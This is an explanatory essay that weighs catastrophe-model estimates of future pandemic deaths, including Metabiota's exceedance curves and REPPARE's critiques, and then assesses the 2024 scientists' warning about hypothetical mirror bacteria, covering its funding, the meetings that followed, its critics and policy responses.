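*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, applies to epidemics a method that catastrophe modellers use for disasters such as earthquakes. Insurers can't price earthquake cover from past claims alone, because a city may go for centuries without a large earthquake. Modellers therefore combine the historical record with scientific knowledge of how such disasters unfold, and simulate far more events than anyone has observed. The study is a chapter in *Disease Control Priorities*, a World Bank series, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, published an earlier version as a working paper.

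The modellers worked in four steps:

1. They used records of past outbreaks to set a range of plausible values for each feature of an epidemic, such as how easily the disease spreads.
2. A computer program picked a value from each range, started an outbreak and simulated its spread around the world, allowing for travel, medical technology and public health measures.
3. Repeated runs produced a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years. These are 100,000 versions of next year, not a forecast of the next 100,000 years.
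4. The modellers counted the years in which an outbreak of a given size began. A yearly chance of 4.2% means 4,200 of the 100,000.

Doing this for every death toll gives an "exceedance curve", which shows the chance of reaching or passing each toll. These are some of the results for respiratory diseases:

| Deaths (at least) | In one year | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 28% in 5 years, 48% in 10 | 80% |
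| 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

The longer-term figures follow from the yearly ones. If the chance of a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths is 4.2% a year, the chance of avoiding one is 95.8% a year. The chance of at least one is then

1 − 0.958¹⁰ ≈ 35% in 10 years

1 − 0.958²⁵ ≈ 66% in 25 years

This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. Madhav and colleagues expect the risk to rise as people travel more and come into closer contact with wild animals, but they left out future improvements in vaccines and surveillance. If such improvements halved the yearly risk after the first ten years, the 25-year figure would fall from 66% to 53%.

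The catalogue also gives an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, but few years would have a death toll near that average. About half of the simulated outbreaks kill 120 people on average, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all deaths.

The respiratory catalogue covers only influenza viruses and coronaviruses. A separate one covers Ebola and similar diseases, which add about 26,000 deaths to the yearly average. Madhav and colleagues left out bacterial diseases, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound.

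### The company behind the estimates

The model came from Metabiota, a company in San Francisco. *How might probability inform policy on pandemics?* (Cheney, 2021) traces the company's history. The virus researcher Nathan Wolfe founded it under another name in 2008 to track new outbreaks. Nita Madhav joined in 2015 after a decade at AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe-modelling firm, and later became chief executive. By 2021 Metabiota was working with an African Union agency on epidemic insurance, which the agency was piloting in Guinea and Uganda, and with a panel on pandemic financing that the G20 group of large economies had set up.

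Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that later absorbed Metabiota, has employed every author of the World Bank chapter except the economist Dean Jamison. The modellers have released some of their data, but Ginkgo treats the rest and the model's code as commercial property. Outsiders can't run the code the way titotal ran the *AI 2027* team's, so they have to judge the model by its description and results.

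### Could 1918 happen again?

The Leeds group, REPPARE (Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness And REsponse agenda), reviewed the working paper for New Zealand's official inquiry into COVID-19 in *When models and reality clash* (2024). Its main criticism is that most of the average of 2.5 million deaths comes from hypothetical disasters larger than any in modern records.

Estimates of the average annual death toll from pandemics depend heavily on the influenza pandemic of 1918. It killed about 50 million people when the world had about a quarter of its present population, equivalent to 200 million deaths today, or roughly 1.9 million a year over the 108 years from 1918 to 2025. Later influenza pandemics and COVID-19, scaled in the same way, together add between 100,000 and 200,000 a year. Anyone who thinks a disaster on the scale of 1918 is still possible will therefore arrive at an average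 fairly close to the modellers', while ruling it out gives a much lower one.

REPPARE thinks a repeat of the 1918 pandemic is very unlikely, because most of the victims probably died of secondary bacterial infections, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics. This is a good reason to expect the same virus to kill fewer people today, but it doesn't show that no virus could kill 100 million. COVID-19, which antibiotics can't cure because it is viral, directly killed roughly 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, by the modellers' reading of a WHO study.

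Madhav and colleagues say their simulations account for medical technology, a point REPPARE overlooks in its criticism. But without the code, outsiders cannot see how many deaths antibiotics prevent in the model, which is the most important unanswered question about the 2.5 million figure.

The objection affects the 35% figure less than it affects the average. If REPPARE is right and pandemics that kill more than 100 million people can no longer happen, removing them from the catalogue lowers the average from 2.5 million deaths a year to about 1.4 million. The yearly chance of at least 10 million deaths falls only from 4.2% to 3.6%, and the ten-year chance from 35% to 31%.

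History provides a rough check on the 4.2% estimate. Between 1920 and 2025, COVID-19 was the only respiratory pandemic to kill at least 10 million people, even after scaling earlier death tolls up to today's population. If the yearly chance had been 4.2% throughout, the probability of no more than one such pandemic in those 106 years would be about 6%. Starting the count in 1918 adds a second pandemic, and the probability of no more than two is about 16%. The record therefore suggests a somewhat lower risk, but it is too short to rule out 4.2%, particularly if the risk has grown.

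REPPARE also misread some of the results. It says the model gives a repeat of 1918 less than a 1% chance per decade, which could fit only the highest estimates of the 1918 death toll. The modellers put the chance of 100 million deaths or more at 5.8%. REPPARE also says the model predicts the highest death rate among people aged 20 to 39. That group has the most deaths because it is large, but the death rate is five times as high among people over 80. *Closing the Deal?*, a later report by REPPARE's researchers (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the 2.5 million to past bacterial outbreaks such as medieval plague, which the model excludes.

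REPPARE further objects that the modellers treated COVID-19 as a natural outbreak, although it may have come from a laboratory. A laboratory origin would change which precautions are worth buying, but it would not make another pandemic less likely overall, because the modellers would have to add the risk of laboratory accidents, which they left out.

### Are outbreaks becoming more common?

Metabiota's database of 2,600 outbreaks since 1918 showed an exponential increase in their frequency. REPPARE argues that much of the apparent increase comes from better detection. Laboratories have had PCR, which helps identify a pathogen by copying its genetic material, only since 1983. Before then, doctors in a poor region might have mistaken a small outbreak of a new virus for the fevers they saw every week.

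As a hypothetical example, if ten outbreaks occurred every year and health workers noticed two in 1970 and six today, the records would show a threefold increase even though the number of outbreaks had not changed. Von Agris and colleagues point to maps from a 2014 study in which the United States and other rich countries had the most recorded outbreaks in 1980, and poorer regions caught up by 2009. North America is unlikely to have been more prone to outbreaks than tropical Africa.

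A related study by Amanda Meadows and colleagues, several of whom worked on the World Bank chapter, also found that deaths from certain animal-borne viruses were rising exponentially. REPPARE showed that this rise depended on two Ebola epidemics, and that without Ebola, deaths in the data declined after 2003. It is hard to justify leaving out Ebola when measuring all such deaths, but a trend that depends on two epidemics is a poor basis for predicting future ones.

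REPPARE's criticism is well supported, and Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that better diagnosis affects the record. But their main figures assume constant risk. They used the rising trend separately, to argue that the true risk is probably higher. If the trend is not real, that argument fails, but the 35% estimate stands unless better detection also led them to set the starting rate of outbreaks too high.

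### Other estimates

Other modellers have also estimated the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. The forecasting company Airfinity put it at 27.5% by 2033, according to Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023). Von Agris and colleagues cite a much lower estimate by Marani and colleagues, who studied epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and expected one as intense as COVID-19 every 129 years. The formula above converts these into comparable figures:

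| Estimate | In one year | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabiota, 2021 | 2.5–3.3% | 22–28% | 47–57% |
| Airfinity, 2023 | 3.2% | 27.5% | 55% |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% | 18–26% | 40–53% |
| Marani and colleagues | 0.8% | 7% | 18% |

The first and third rows come from the same team, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Marani and colleagues got the lowest figure even though they used only data from before antibiotics were widely available.

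The World Bank chapter's estimate for a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is also hard to reconcile with its other results. Madhav and colleagues put COVID-19's reported toll at 6.5 million by the end of 2022, and the yearly chance of a pandemic at least that deadly at 2–3%. Yet they give a 4.2% chance of at least 10 million deaths, and the chance of at least 6.5 million can't be lower than that. On their curve, a chance of 2–3% corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. They may have adjusted for unreported deaths, but their discussion of COVID-19 gives only the reported toll.

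### Known diseases and uncertain ones

REPPARE worries that money for pandemics will come out of budgets for diseases that kill people every year. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year and malaria more than 600,000. The WHO and the World Bank have estimated that pandemic preparedness needs $31.1 billion a year, whereas malaria programmes receive about $3.9 billion.

For comparison, REPPARE calculated that epidemics killed an average of 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID-19, after scaling to today's population. That average almost certainly excludes the influenza pandemic of 1968, because a million deaths spread over 50 years come to 20,000 a year. Adding the years 2020 to 2022, with 6.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths, would raise the average to about 140,000. An average that leaves out the worst years is a poor measure of pandemic risk, because most of the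 deaths occur in those years.

Whether the spending is justified also depends on how many deaths it would prevent, not just on how many people pandemics kill. Suppose that $31.1 billion a year would prevent a tenth of pandemic deaths, a share invented for this example. With 2.5 million deaths a year, each life saved would cost about $124,000. With 150,000 deaths a year, roughly the historical average without 1918, it would cost about $2 million.

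In response to the general worry about wasted money, Madhav and colleagues argue that better laboratories and surveillance also help against everyday diseases. That is true of some measures, such as testing, but much less true of a stockpile for a virus that never arrives. REPPARE is right that the victims' age also matters. Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, while malaria mainly kills children. But a pandemic can also kill younger people, as the 2009 pandemic did.

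### Funding and peer review

Norway's aid agency and a research centre at the University of Bergen funded the World Bank chapter. Its acknowledgements mention feedback from colleagues and at meetings, but no formal peer review. The related study by Meadows and colleagues appeared in *BMJ Global Health*, a peer-reviewed journal.

REPPARE published both of its critiques as university reports, although the 2026 report cites journal articles for some related arguments. The Brownstone Institute in the United States supported the 2026 report and published REPPARE's commentary on the same subject. One of REPPARE's four researchers, David Bell, was involved in 2021 with a group critical of the global response to COVID-19. Three years before REPPARE reviewed the working paper, Cheney quoted Bell's warning that emphasizing pandemics could lead to neglect of malaria and tuberculosis.

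Both sides had something at stake. Ginkgo has a commercial interest in demand for pandemic modelling, and REPPARE had a sceptical member and, by 2026, a sympathetic funder. Readers can set these interests aside wherever they can check the work, for example by comparing REPPARE's 1% with the modellers' 5.8%, or by seeing that two Ebola epidemics drive a trend. Ginkgo's interest matters more for the unpublished code, where readers have to trust the company.

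### How the numbers reached official appeals

Madhav and colleagues warned readers not to treat their estimates as precise. They gave no margin of error for the 2.5 million because the one they could calculate would have been misleadingly narrow. It covered only chance variation within the catalogue and left out the possibility that the model was wrong, which Ord and colleagues included in the collider estimates.

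The Center for Global Development's early summary left out some of these cautions. It explains well that rare disasters drive the average, and says that the estimates cover only part of the risk. But it gives the 35% and 66% figures without mentioning that they are based on constant risk, and calls another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years a "coin flip". The chapter also uses that comparison, but includes the range of 40–53%.

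The G20 High Level Independent Panel wrote in the summary of its first report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), that there was "every likelihood" of another pandemic within a decade. Metabiota, whose analysis the panel used in an annex to the report, put the chance of one as deadly as COVID-19 at 22–28%. The two statements are compatible because a mild pandemic like that of 2009 would also count, but few ministers reading the summary in 2021 would have been thinking of a mild one.

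*Closing the Deal* (2025), the second report of the G20 High Level Independent Panel, says that respiratory pandemics will kill roughly 2.5 million people a year on average. It gives no range and does not say how much of the total comes from the very largest events. It also cites the working paper as evidence that epidemics are becoming more frequent, although the paper's main estimates assume constant risk. The panel asked for at least $15 billion a year in international funding and for every country to spend 0.1–0.2% of its national income on preparedness.

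Besides estimating the death toll, the panel put the average cost of future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year. The figure comes from a paper by the economist Rachel Glennerster, a member of the panel, and her colleagues. According to von Agris and colleagues, it assumes a pandemic like COVID-19 once in 105 years, whereas Madhav and colleagues expect one every 33 to 50 years. The panel used both estimates to support the same request without telling readers that they differ on the risk by a factor of two or three. Von Agris and colleagues also object that the $700 billion includes the cost of lockdowns, which governments might not repeat.

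The National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* reports that the panel's secretariat has support from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The panel recommended more money for CEPI, which promotes a plan to produce vaccines within 100 days of an outbreak.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank created in 2018, announced its final report in a news release, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). The release gives no probability of a pandemic but says that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging. The evidence on damage comes from six international emergencies in a decade, a small number from which to infer a trend.

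The Board's claim about frequency is open to REPPARE's objection because it relies on a count of detections. According to The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026), the Board reported that the WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015. The Board acknowledged that faster detection may have stopped more outbreaks from growing into large epidemics, but the news release omits this.

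The Independent Panel (2026), which Clark and Johnson Sirleaf led and which had assessed the response to COVID-19, went further. It wrote in May that pandemics "pose existential risk" and called for ambitious commitments at a UN meeting in September. The modellers' estimates don't support that wording. Even their once-in-1,000-years respiratory pandemic would kill about 220 million people, or just under 3% of humanity, which would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. An argument for existential risk would have to rely on something the model leaves out, such as an engineered pathogen or the collapse of society.

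### A new attempt at risk assessment

In 2021 Ben Oppenheim, then a vice president at Metabiota, told Cheney that the world needed a body like the IPCC for pandemic risk. There was still no such scientific synthesis in 2025, according to The Independent Panel's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025). The G20's panel has asked for a global assessment every two years, and the Monitoring Board, whose mandate ends in 2026, wants permanent independent monitoring.

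*Pandemic Risk Assessment*, a briefing from the UN Foundation and the US National Academy of Medicine, describes a plan to combine evidence from fields such as epidemiology, ecology, genetics and economics, and estimate the danger from different pathogens. The organisers do not intend to predict when or where the next pandemic will start, or to replace existing checks on countries' readiness. After a workshop in Rio de Janeiro in 2024 and meetings in Washington in 2025, they are still settling the scientific questions and trying out formats for a future report.

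The project could test the disputed figures by asking several teams to estimate the same thing, using the same definition of a death and the same threshold, and to publish their code. Its steering group of 18 includes experts from many institutions who could help, but the group is not independent of the earlier work. Oppenheim, one of its two technical leads, and Jamison, a member, both co-wrote the disputed estimates. Victor Dzau co-chairs both this group and the G20's panel. None of REPPARE's four researchers belongs to the steering group.

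## Mirror life: warnings about an organism that does not yet exist

Madhav and colleagues estimated the danger from natural influenza viruses and coronaviruses, but not from anything scientists might build. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that "mirror bacteria", hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, could kill people, animals and plants around the world. They asked other researchers to look for mistakes in their reasoning. Nobody can test the whole argument by experiment without first making the organism, which the group wants to prevent.

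### Handedness and the claim

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. Molecules in the body often work by fitting together, and Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compared them to hands and gloves in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. A reversed molecule may not fit. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies can't use it.

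A mirror bacterium would have all its chiral molecules reversed. Left alone with food it could use, it would behave just like its ordinary counterpart. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, were worried about what would happen when it met other organisms:

1. Immune systems detect many invaders by the fit between chiral molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium.
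2. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed the host.
3. Outdoors, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them.
4. If mirror bacteria then spread through soil and water, people, animals and crops would face infection again and again.

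The group could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". It thought that even a mirror bacterium able to infect fewer species could do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

This claim describes a mechanism, and the article gives no probability for it. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively, IFLScience reported.

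The article estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. In a slide presentation the following April, *Mirror life* (2025), members of the group estimated that it would take 15 to 30 years at the normal pace of research, and more than ten years even with a dedicated effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. They called these estimates highly uncertain. Since then, researchers in Minnesota have assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. That cell is neither mirror life nor fully alive, but it makes the longer estimates seem less reliable.

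### People who had wanted to build it

As early as 1992, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that ordinary life would have no way to attack an escaped mirror organism. Few biologists took much notice, because nobody was close to making one. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how some of them changed their minds.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, remembered that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. Adamala shared a grant from the foundation that year to explore the technology.

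Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological dangers, including mirror life. Esvelt became alarmed and in February 2022 described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not find one and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who couldn't either. By late 2023 a working group had formed. Its members tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

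The immunologist Timothy Hand was sceptical at first. The body can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he saw no reason why a mirror shape should be special. But the immune system has to detect an invader and process its molecules before it makes most antibodies, and Hand found that those earlier steps depend heavily on handedness. He followed up his objection as a good referee would, though he ended up as a co-author.

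Several members had a professional reason to hope the warning was wrong. Glass had spent much of the previous 20 years on synthetic cells and said the discussions made him feel ill. A warning deserves more weight from people who would have to give up their own project than from people whose income depends on finding dangers.

The number of signatures is less informative. The argument passed from Esvelt to Relman, and from Relman to experts Relman knew well. Getting 38 signatures would be impressive if 45 experts had studied the argument, but much less so if 200 had, and the article would list the same names in either case. The co-authors also worked through the argument together, so they are not 38 independent reviewers.

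### What the journal published and who paid

The three-page *Science* article by Adamala and colleagues is a "Policy Forum", a commentary rather than a report of new experiments, and one library database lists it as "Editorial Material". Most of the evidence is in a 299-page technical report that the group released through Stanford University's digital repository. That report draws on earlier experiments by other scientists, but no journal published it, so it is grey literature. The article's publication in *Science* is therefore not evidence that journal referees checked the longer report's immunology and ecology.

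The working group's range of expertise partly made up for this. Its members included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and people who build synthetic cells, and few journals would have found referees in all those fields for one paper. But the members were less independent than outside referees, because they were checking an argument they would sign themselves.

Open Philanthropy was involved from the start. It funded Esvelt and helped support the group's work, and its staff member James Wagstaff went with Relman to explain the danger to Glass. The Venter Institute states on its web page about the research, *Risks of mirror bacteria*, that neither it nor its staff received funding for the work.

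Wagstaff left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to set up and lead the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that promotes discussion of the risk, and returned to the funder in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *James Wagstaff*. James Smith, a co-author of the *Science* article, now leads the fund. Its donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which gave it $30,000 in 2024, according to the foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024).

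Open Philanthropy helped pay for both the original inquiry and much of the discussion that followed. Cremer and Kemp worried about this kind of concentration in funding. But Open Philanthropy also paid somebody to examine a danger that the specialists had overlooked for years. Outsiders would still learn more from a review by people with no connection to the fund or the 38 co-authors.

### Paris, Manchester and Singapore

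The group had promised to hold discussions in 2025, and most of the main meetings had close links to it.

| Meeting | Link to the group or the fund | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, June 2025 | The fund organised it with the Institut Pasteur, whose president is a co-author | Agreement that nobody should create mirror life |
| Manchester, September 2025 | A co-author's laboratory hosted it | Discussion of synthetic cells and genomes |
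| Washington, September 2025 | The fund asked for it and paid for it | Published proceedings without recommendations |
| Singapore, September 2026 | A co-author's university co-hosted it | To share knowledge and develop recommendations on governance |

Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders joined the workshops in Paris. They concluded, according to Institut Pasteur (2025), that mirror life posed unprecedented risks whatever its benefits, that nobody should make it, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. The Institut Pasteur's president, Yasmine Belkaid, also advises the fund, so the meeting was a poor test of whether scientists with no link to the group would agree.

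Slightly better evidence of agreement comes from a February 2025 meeting of biologists at Asilomar in California, held 50 years after a conference there on the safety of genetic engineering. A reporter for *Science* wrote that nobody at the meeting argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks.

People can oppose making mirror bacteria without agreeing on how dangerous they would be. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 30% chance and someone who thinks it has a 0.1% chance may both oppose making an organism that has almost no use. The meetings are therefore good evidence that few scientists want mirror bacteria, but weaker evidence that most of them expect a disaster.

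### The workshop in Washington

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held the workshop on 29 and 30 September 2025, with 26 presentations. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that the fund requested the workshop and, in the acknowledgements, that the fund also paid for it and helped decide its scope. National Academies staff put Smith first on the agenda.

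The fund had only partial control over the workshop. A committee of eight, none of them a co-author of the *Science* article, planned the sessions and gave much of the first day to the uses of mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs. The speakers included sceptics and several of the co-authors. But the workshop's seven official questions were about the state of the science, its risks and benefits, and how to manage them, and none required the participants to decide whether the 2024 warning was right.

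Even a workshop with no sponsor could not have given an official answer. The National Academies distinguish between two kinds of publication:

| | Consensus study | Workshop proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Findings, usually with recommendations, that a committee of experts agrees on | A record of what speakers said |
| Review | Independent peer review of the committee's report | Outside reviewers comment on a draft of the record |
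| Status | The National Academies' own position | The opinions of individual participants |

The reviewers of the mirror-life proceedings did not have to endorse the contents and did not see the final version. It would be wrong to cite the document as a National Academies finding for or against the warning.

It is still useful as a record of opinion, because the participants sounded much less certain than the experts in Paris. The microbiologist Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Romy Chakraborty thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Nicholas Adams, one of the committee's two chairs, suggested that natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. Wagstaff called for a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts' assessments. Participants also listed basic questions that nobody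 could answer, including how quickly an immune system would respond to a mirror cell and whether predators would eat one.

The fund paid for a meeting where people openly doubted parts of its case, and those doubts were published. A consensus study would be a stronger check, especially if a sponsor with no position on mirror life paid for it.

Some later policy work assumes the group's conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has convened experts to recommend how to prevent the creation of mirror life, and the fund supports the project's secretariat. The experts can work out which rules would be practical, but they won't test whether the danger is real.

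### Zhu's case against broad restrictions

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, is the best-known critic of a broad halt. In a *Nature* commentary, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) called for an effort to bridge the divergent views. Turner (2025) summarizes the argument sympathetically in *Mirror Life*.

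Zhu thinks that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Scientists would have to make thousands of complex components, fold them correctly and put them together in the right order, which they have not yet managed even for a natural cell. Zhu also says that mirror molecules could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them only mildly. In Zhu's view, stopping the research now would be like banning molecular cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin.

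Much of this is compatible with the *Science* article. Adamala and colleagues also thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and they wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They proposed stopping people from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.

The sharpest disagreement is over a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins, and Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery drastically. Adamala would draw the line at making one, because she thinks the rest of the path to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. At the workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington also suggested a mirror ribosome as a possible red line, although he doubts that mirror life is a serious threat.

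A simple calculation shows why people who agree about the organism can disagree about the ribosome. Let B be the number of lives that a piece of research would save, H the number of deaths in a catastrophe, and p the amount by which the research raises the chance of that catastrophe. Counting only lives, the research is worth doing if

B > p × H

Suppose, using invented figures, that mirror bacteria would save 10,000 lives by making drugs cheaper, and that a catastrophe caused by the bacteria would kill a billion people. Creating them would be a mistake if the probability of catastrophe were greater than 10,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one in 100,000. Even a strong sceptic might hesitate to claim that the probability is lower than that.

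For a mirror ribosome, p has two parts:

p = r × c

where r is the extra chance that somebody builds a mirror bacterium because the ribosome exists, and c is the chance that the bacterium causes the catastrophe. If r is 1% and c is 10%, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 billion, or a million lives. If r is only 0.01%, the loss is 10,000 lives, and a moderately useful family of drugs could justify the work. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between the ribosome and a living cell, so his r is low. Adamala's is high. More research on immune systems would help to estimate c but would not settle this part of the dispute.

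The benefit is uncertain too. Chemists already make some drugs almost entirely from mirror amino acids without a mirror ribosome, so B should include only the additional lives that faster or cheaper production would save.

Esvelt wants the work paused, perhaps indefinitely, and argues that no small economic gain is worth risking humanity's future. If H includes everyone who might ever live, the acceptable p falls almost to zero, and the formula would rule out nearly any research with a faint connection to mirror life. Cremer and Kemp had warned about using enormous numbers this way. Such numbers aren't needed to argue against making mirror bacteria, since a billion deaths are enough in the example.

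Turner also borrows a historical argument from the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus. People once feared disasters from recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops, and the disasters never came. That record is a fair reason to distrust alarm about biotechnology in general, but it is weaker evidence about mirror life, because scientists in the 1970s restricted their own experiments until they had safety rules, and nobody can know what would have happened without them. Those technologies also had large benefits, while even critics of the warning seldom claim that a living mirror bacterium would have many.

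### Would mirror bacteria survive?

Other critics doubt the biology behind the warnings. Some point out that sugar chains called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on disease-causing microbes, and that immune systems can recognise both. Reversed handedness therefore doesn't always hide a molecule from the immune system. But nearly all of a mirror bacterium's molecules would be reversed, so recognising one kind might not be enough to stop an infection.

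The ecological part of the warning is harder to assess. Members of the group expected mirror bacteria to reproduce somewhat more slowly than ordinary ones, because they could use less of the available food, and to die much less often, because few things would attack them. Whether a population grows depends on the difference between those rates:

growth rate = birth rate − death rate

If an ordinary bacterium has a birth rate and a death rate of 1 per day, its numbers stay steady. If its mirror version had a birth rate of 0.6 and a death rate of 0.3, its numbers would grow at 0.3 per day and double about every 2.3 days until something else limited them. If food were so scarce that the birth rate was only 0.2, the same population would shrink at 0.1 per day and halve about every week. Both sets of figures are invented, and both fit the group's general reasoning that mirror bacteria would have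 less food and fewer enemies. The warning about ecosystems depends on the lack of enemies lowering the death rate by more than the lack of food lowers the birth rate. Nobody has measured either effect, because mirror bacteria don't yet exist.

The death rate also includes deaths from causes other than predators. David Bikard, who heads synthetic biology at the Institut Pasteur, said that current data suggest a mirror bacterium could survive outdoors, but that the environment might turn out to be toxic to it. Speakers at the Washington workshop raised survivorship bias. Biologists know most about organisms that succeeded, and the fossil record contains many that failed, so a new kind of organism may be more likely to die out than one would expect from its living relatives.

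Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously challenged the main hypothesis. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Adamala and colleagues want mirror life to remain off limits unless compelling evidence shows that it is safe, while Zhu and other critics want stronger evidence of danger before anyone restricts early research. The group's rule seems reasonable for the organism itself, because an escape might be impossible to reverse and little is lost by waiting. It is harder to justify for research with medical uses.

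Scientists can safely test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The Institut Pasteur describes another approach, in which researchers put ordinary bacteria into an environment made of mirror molecules. By symmetry, an ordinary bacterium in a mirror environment should fare as a mirror bacterium would in an ordinary one. This could show how well the bacteria feed and grow, but it could not reproduce a whole ecosystem or a living patient.

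Ellington ranks the danger at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but he also thinks too much is unknown for a proper risk assessment. His low ranking therefore rests on personal judgement as much as the group's concern does.

### Decisions by funders and governments

Before anyone had settled these questions, the Sloan Foundation and other large charities announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules.

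The United States went furthest. In July 2026 it classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities) and banned federal funding for it. A federal agency had been funding the first steps towards mirror life in 2019.

These measures do not amount to a worldwide ban, because UNESCO's committee can only recommend and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. A funder can also refuse to pay for mirror bacteria without confirming the biology, since it gives up very little by refusing. If the restrictions succeed, no one will build the organism and the full warning will stay untested. Beard and colleagues had noted this problem with warnings that lead people to act.

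### RAND's principles and the original announcement

By 2026 few people outside specialist circles had heard of mirror life, and governments had no plan for explaining it. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, recommended five principles:

- Make the information accessible.
- Be transparent.
- Use analogies carefully.
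- Tailor messages to particular audiences.
- Anticipate objections, misperceptions and inaccuracies.

One of RAND's seven contributors, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the 2024 warning. The principles are advice to governments and appeared 19 months after the announcement, so the scientists could not have followed them. They are still a fair standard for judging what the group told the public.

The announcement was accessible and suited to different readers. The Venter Institute's page explains the danger in a few short paragraphs, the *Science* article is written for researchers, and the technical report gives specialists the details to check. Before publication, members of the group also briefed officials from the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments.

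The article was fairly open about its uncertainty. Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", said that most of them had begun as sceptics, and disclosed that some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. But they gave not even a rough range of probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a disaster that the group "cannot rule out" has a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Kay's remark that nobody knew enough for a definitive estimate would have been worth including, and experiments suggest that such candour does little to reduce trust in a source. The Venter Institute's page was less open about funding. It mentions only the institute's own lack of funding, not that Open Philanthropy had helped to support the work.

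The analogies only partly work. Adamala's glove explains why immune cells might fail to grip a mirror bacterium, but a listener may wonder how something that doesn't fit the human body could harm it. The analogy leaves out that bacteria can do damage just by multiplying unchecked. The article's comparison with an invasive species conveys how the microbes might spread, but ecologists call a species invasive after it has thrived in a new place, and whether mirror bacteria would thrive is in dispute.

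"Pandemic" was a worse choice of word, because most people would imagine a disease passing from person to person, while the article describes microbes in the environment that infect many species. The co-author Mark Davis used it in an interview published by Stanford (2024), saying that mirror life "could be the ultimate pandemic". He also said there was no guarantee that mirror organisms wouldn't eat everything in the ecosystem, then admitted that this was "probably pushing it". Relman later spoke of a pandemic of unprecedented scale, but only if mirror bacteria had already become widespread. The Scientist ran the headline *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025). The *Science* article had made a smaller, though still terrible, claim when it warned of lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

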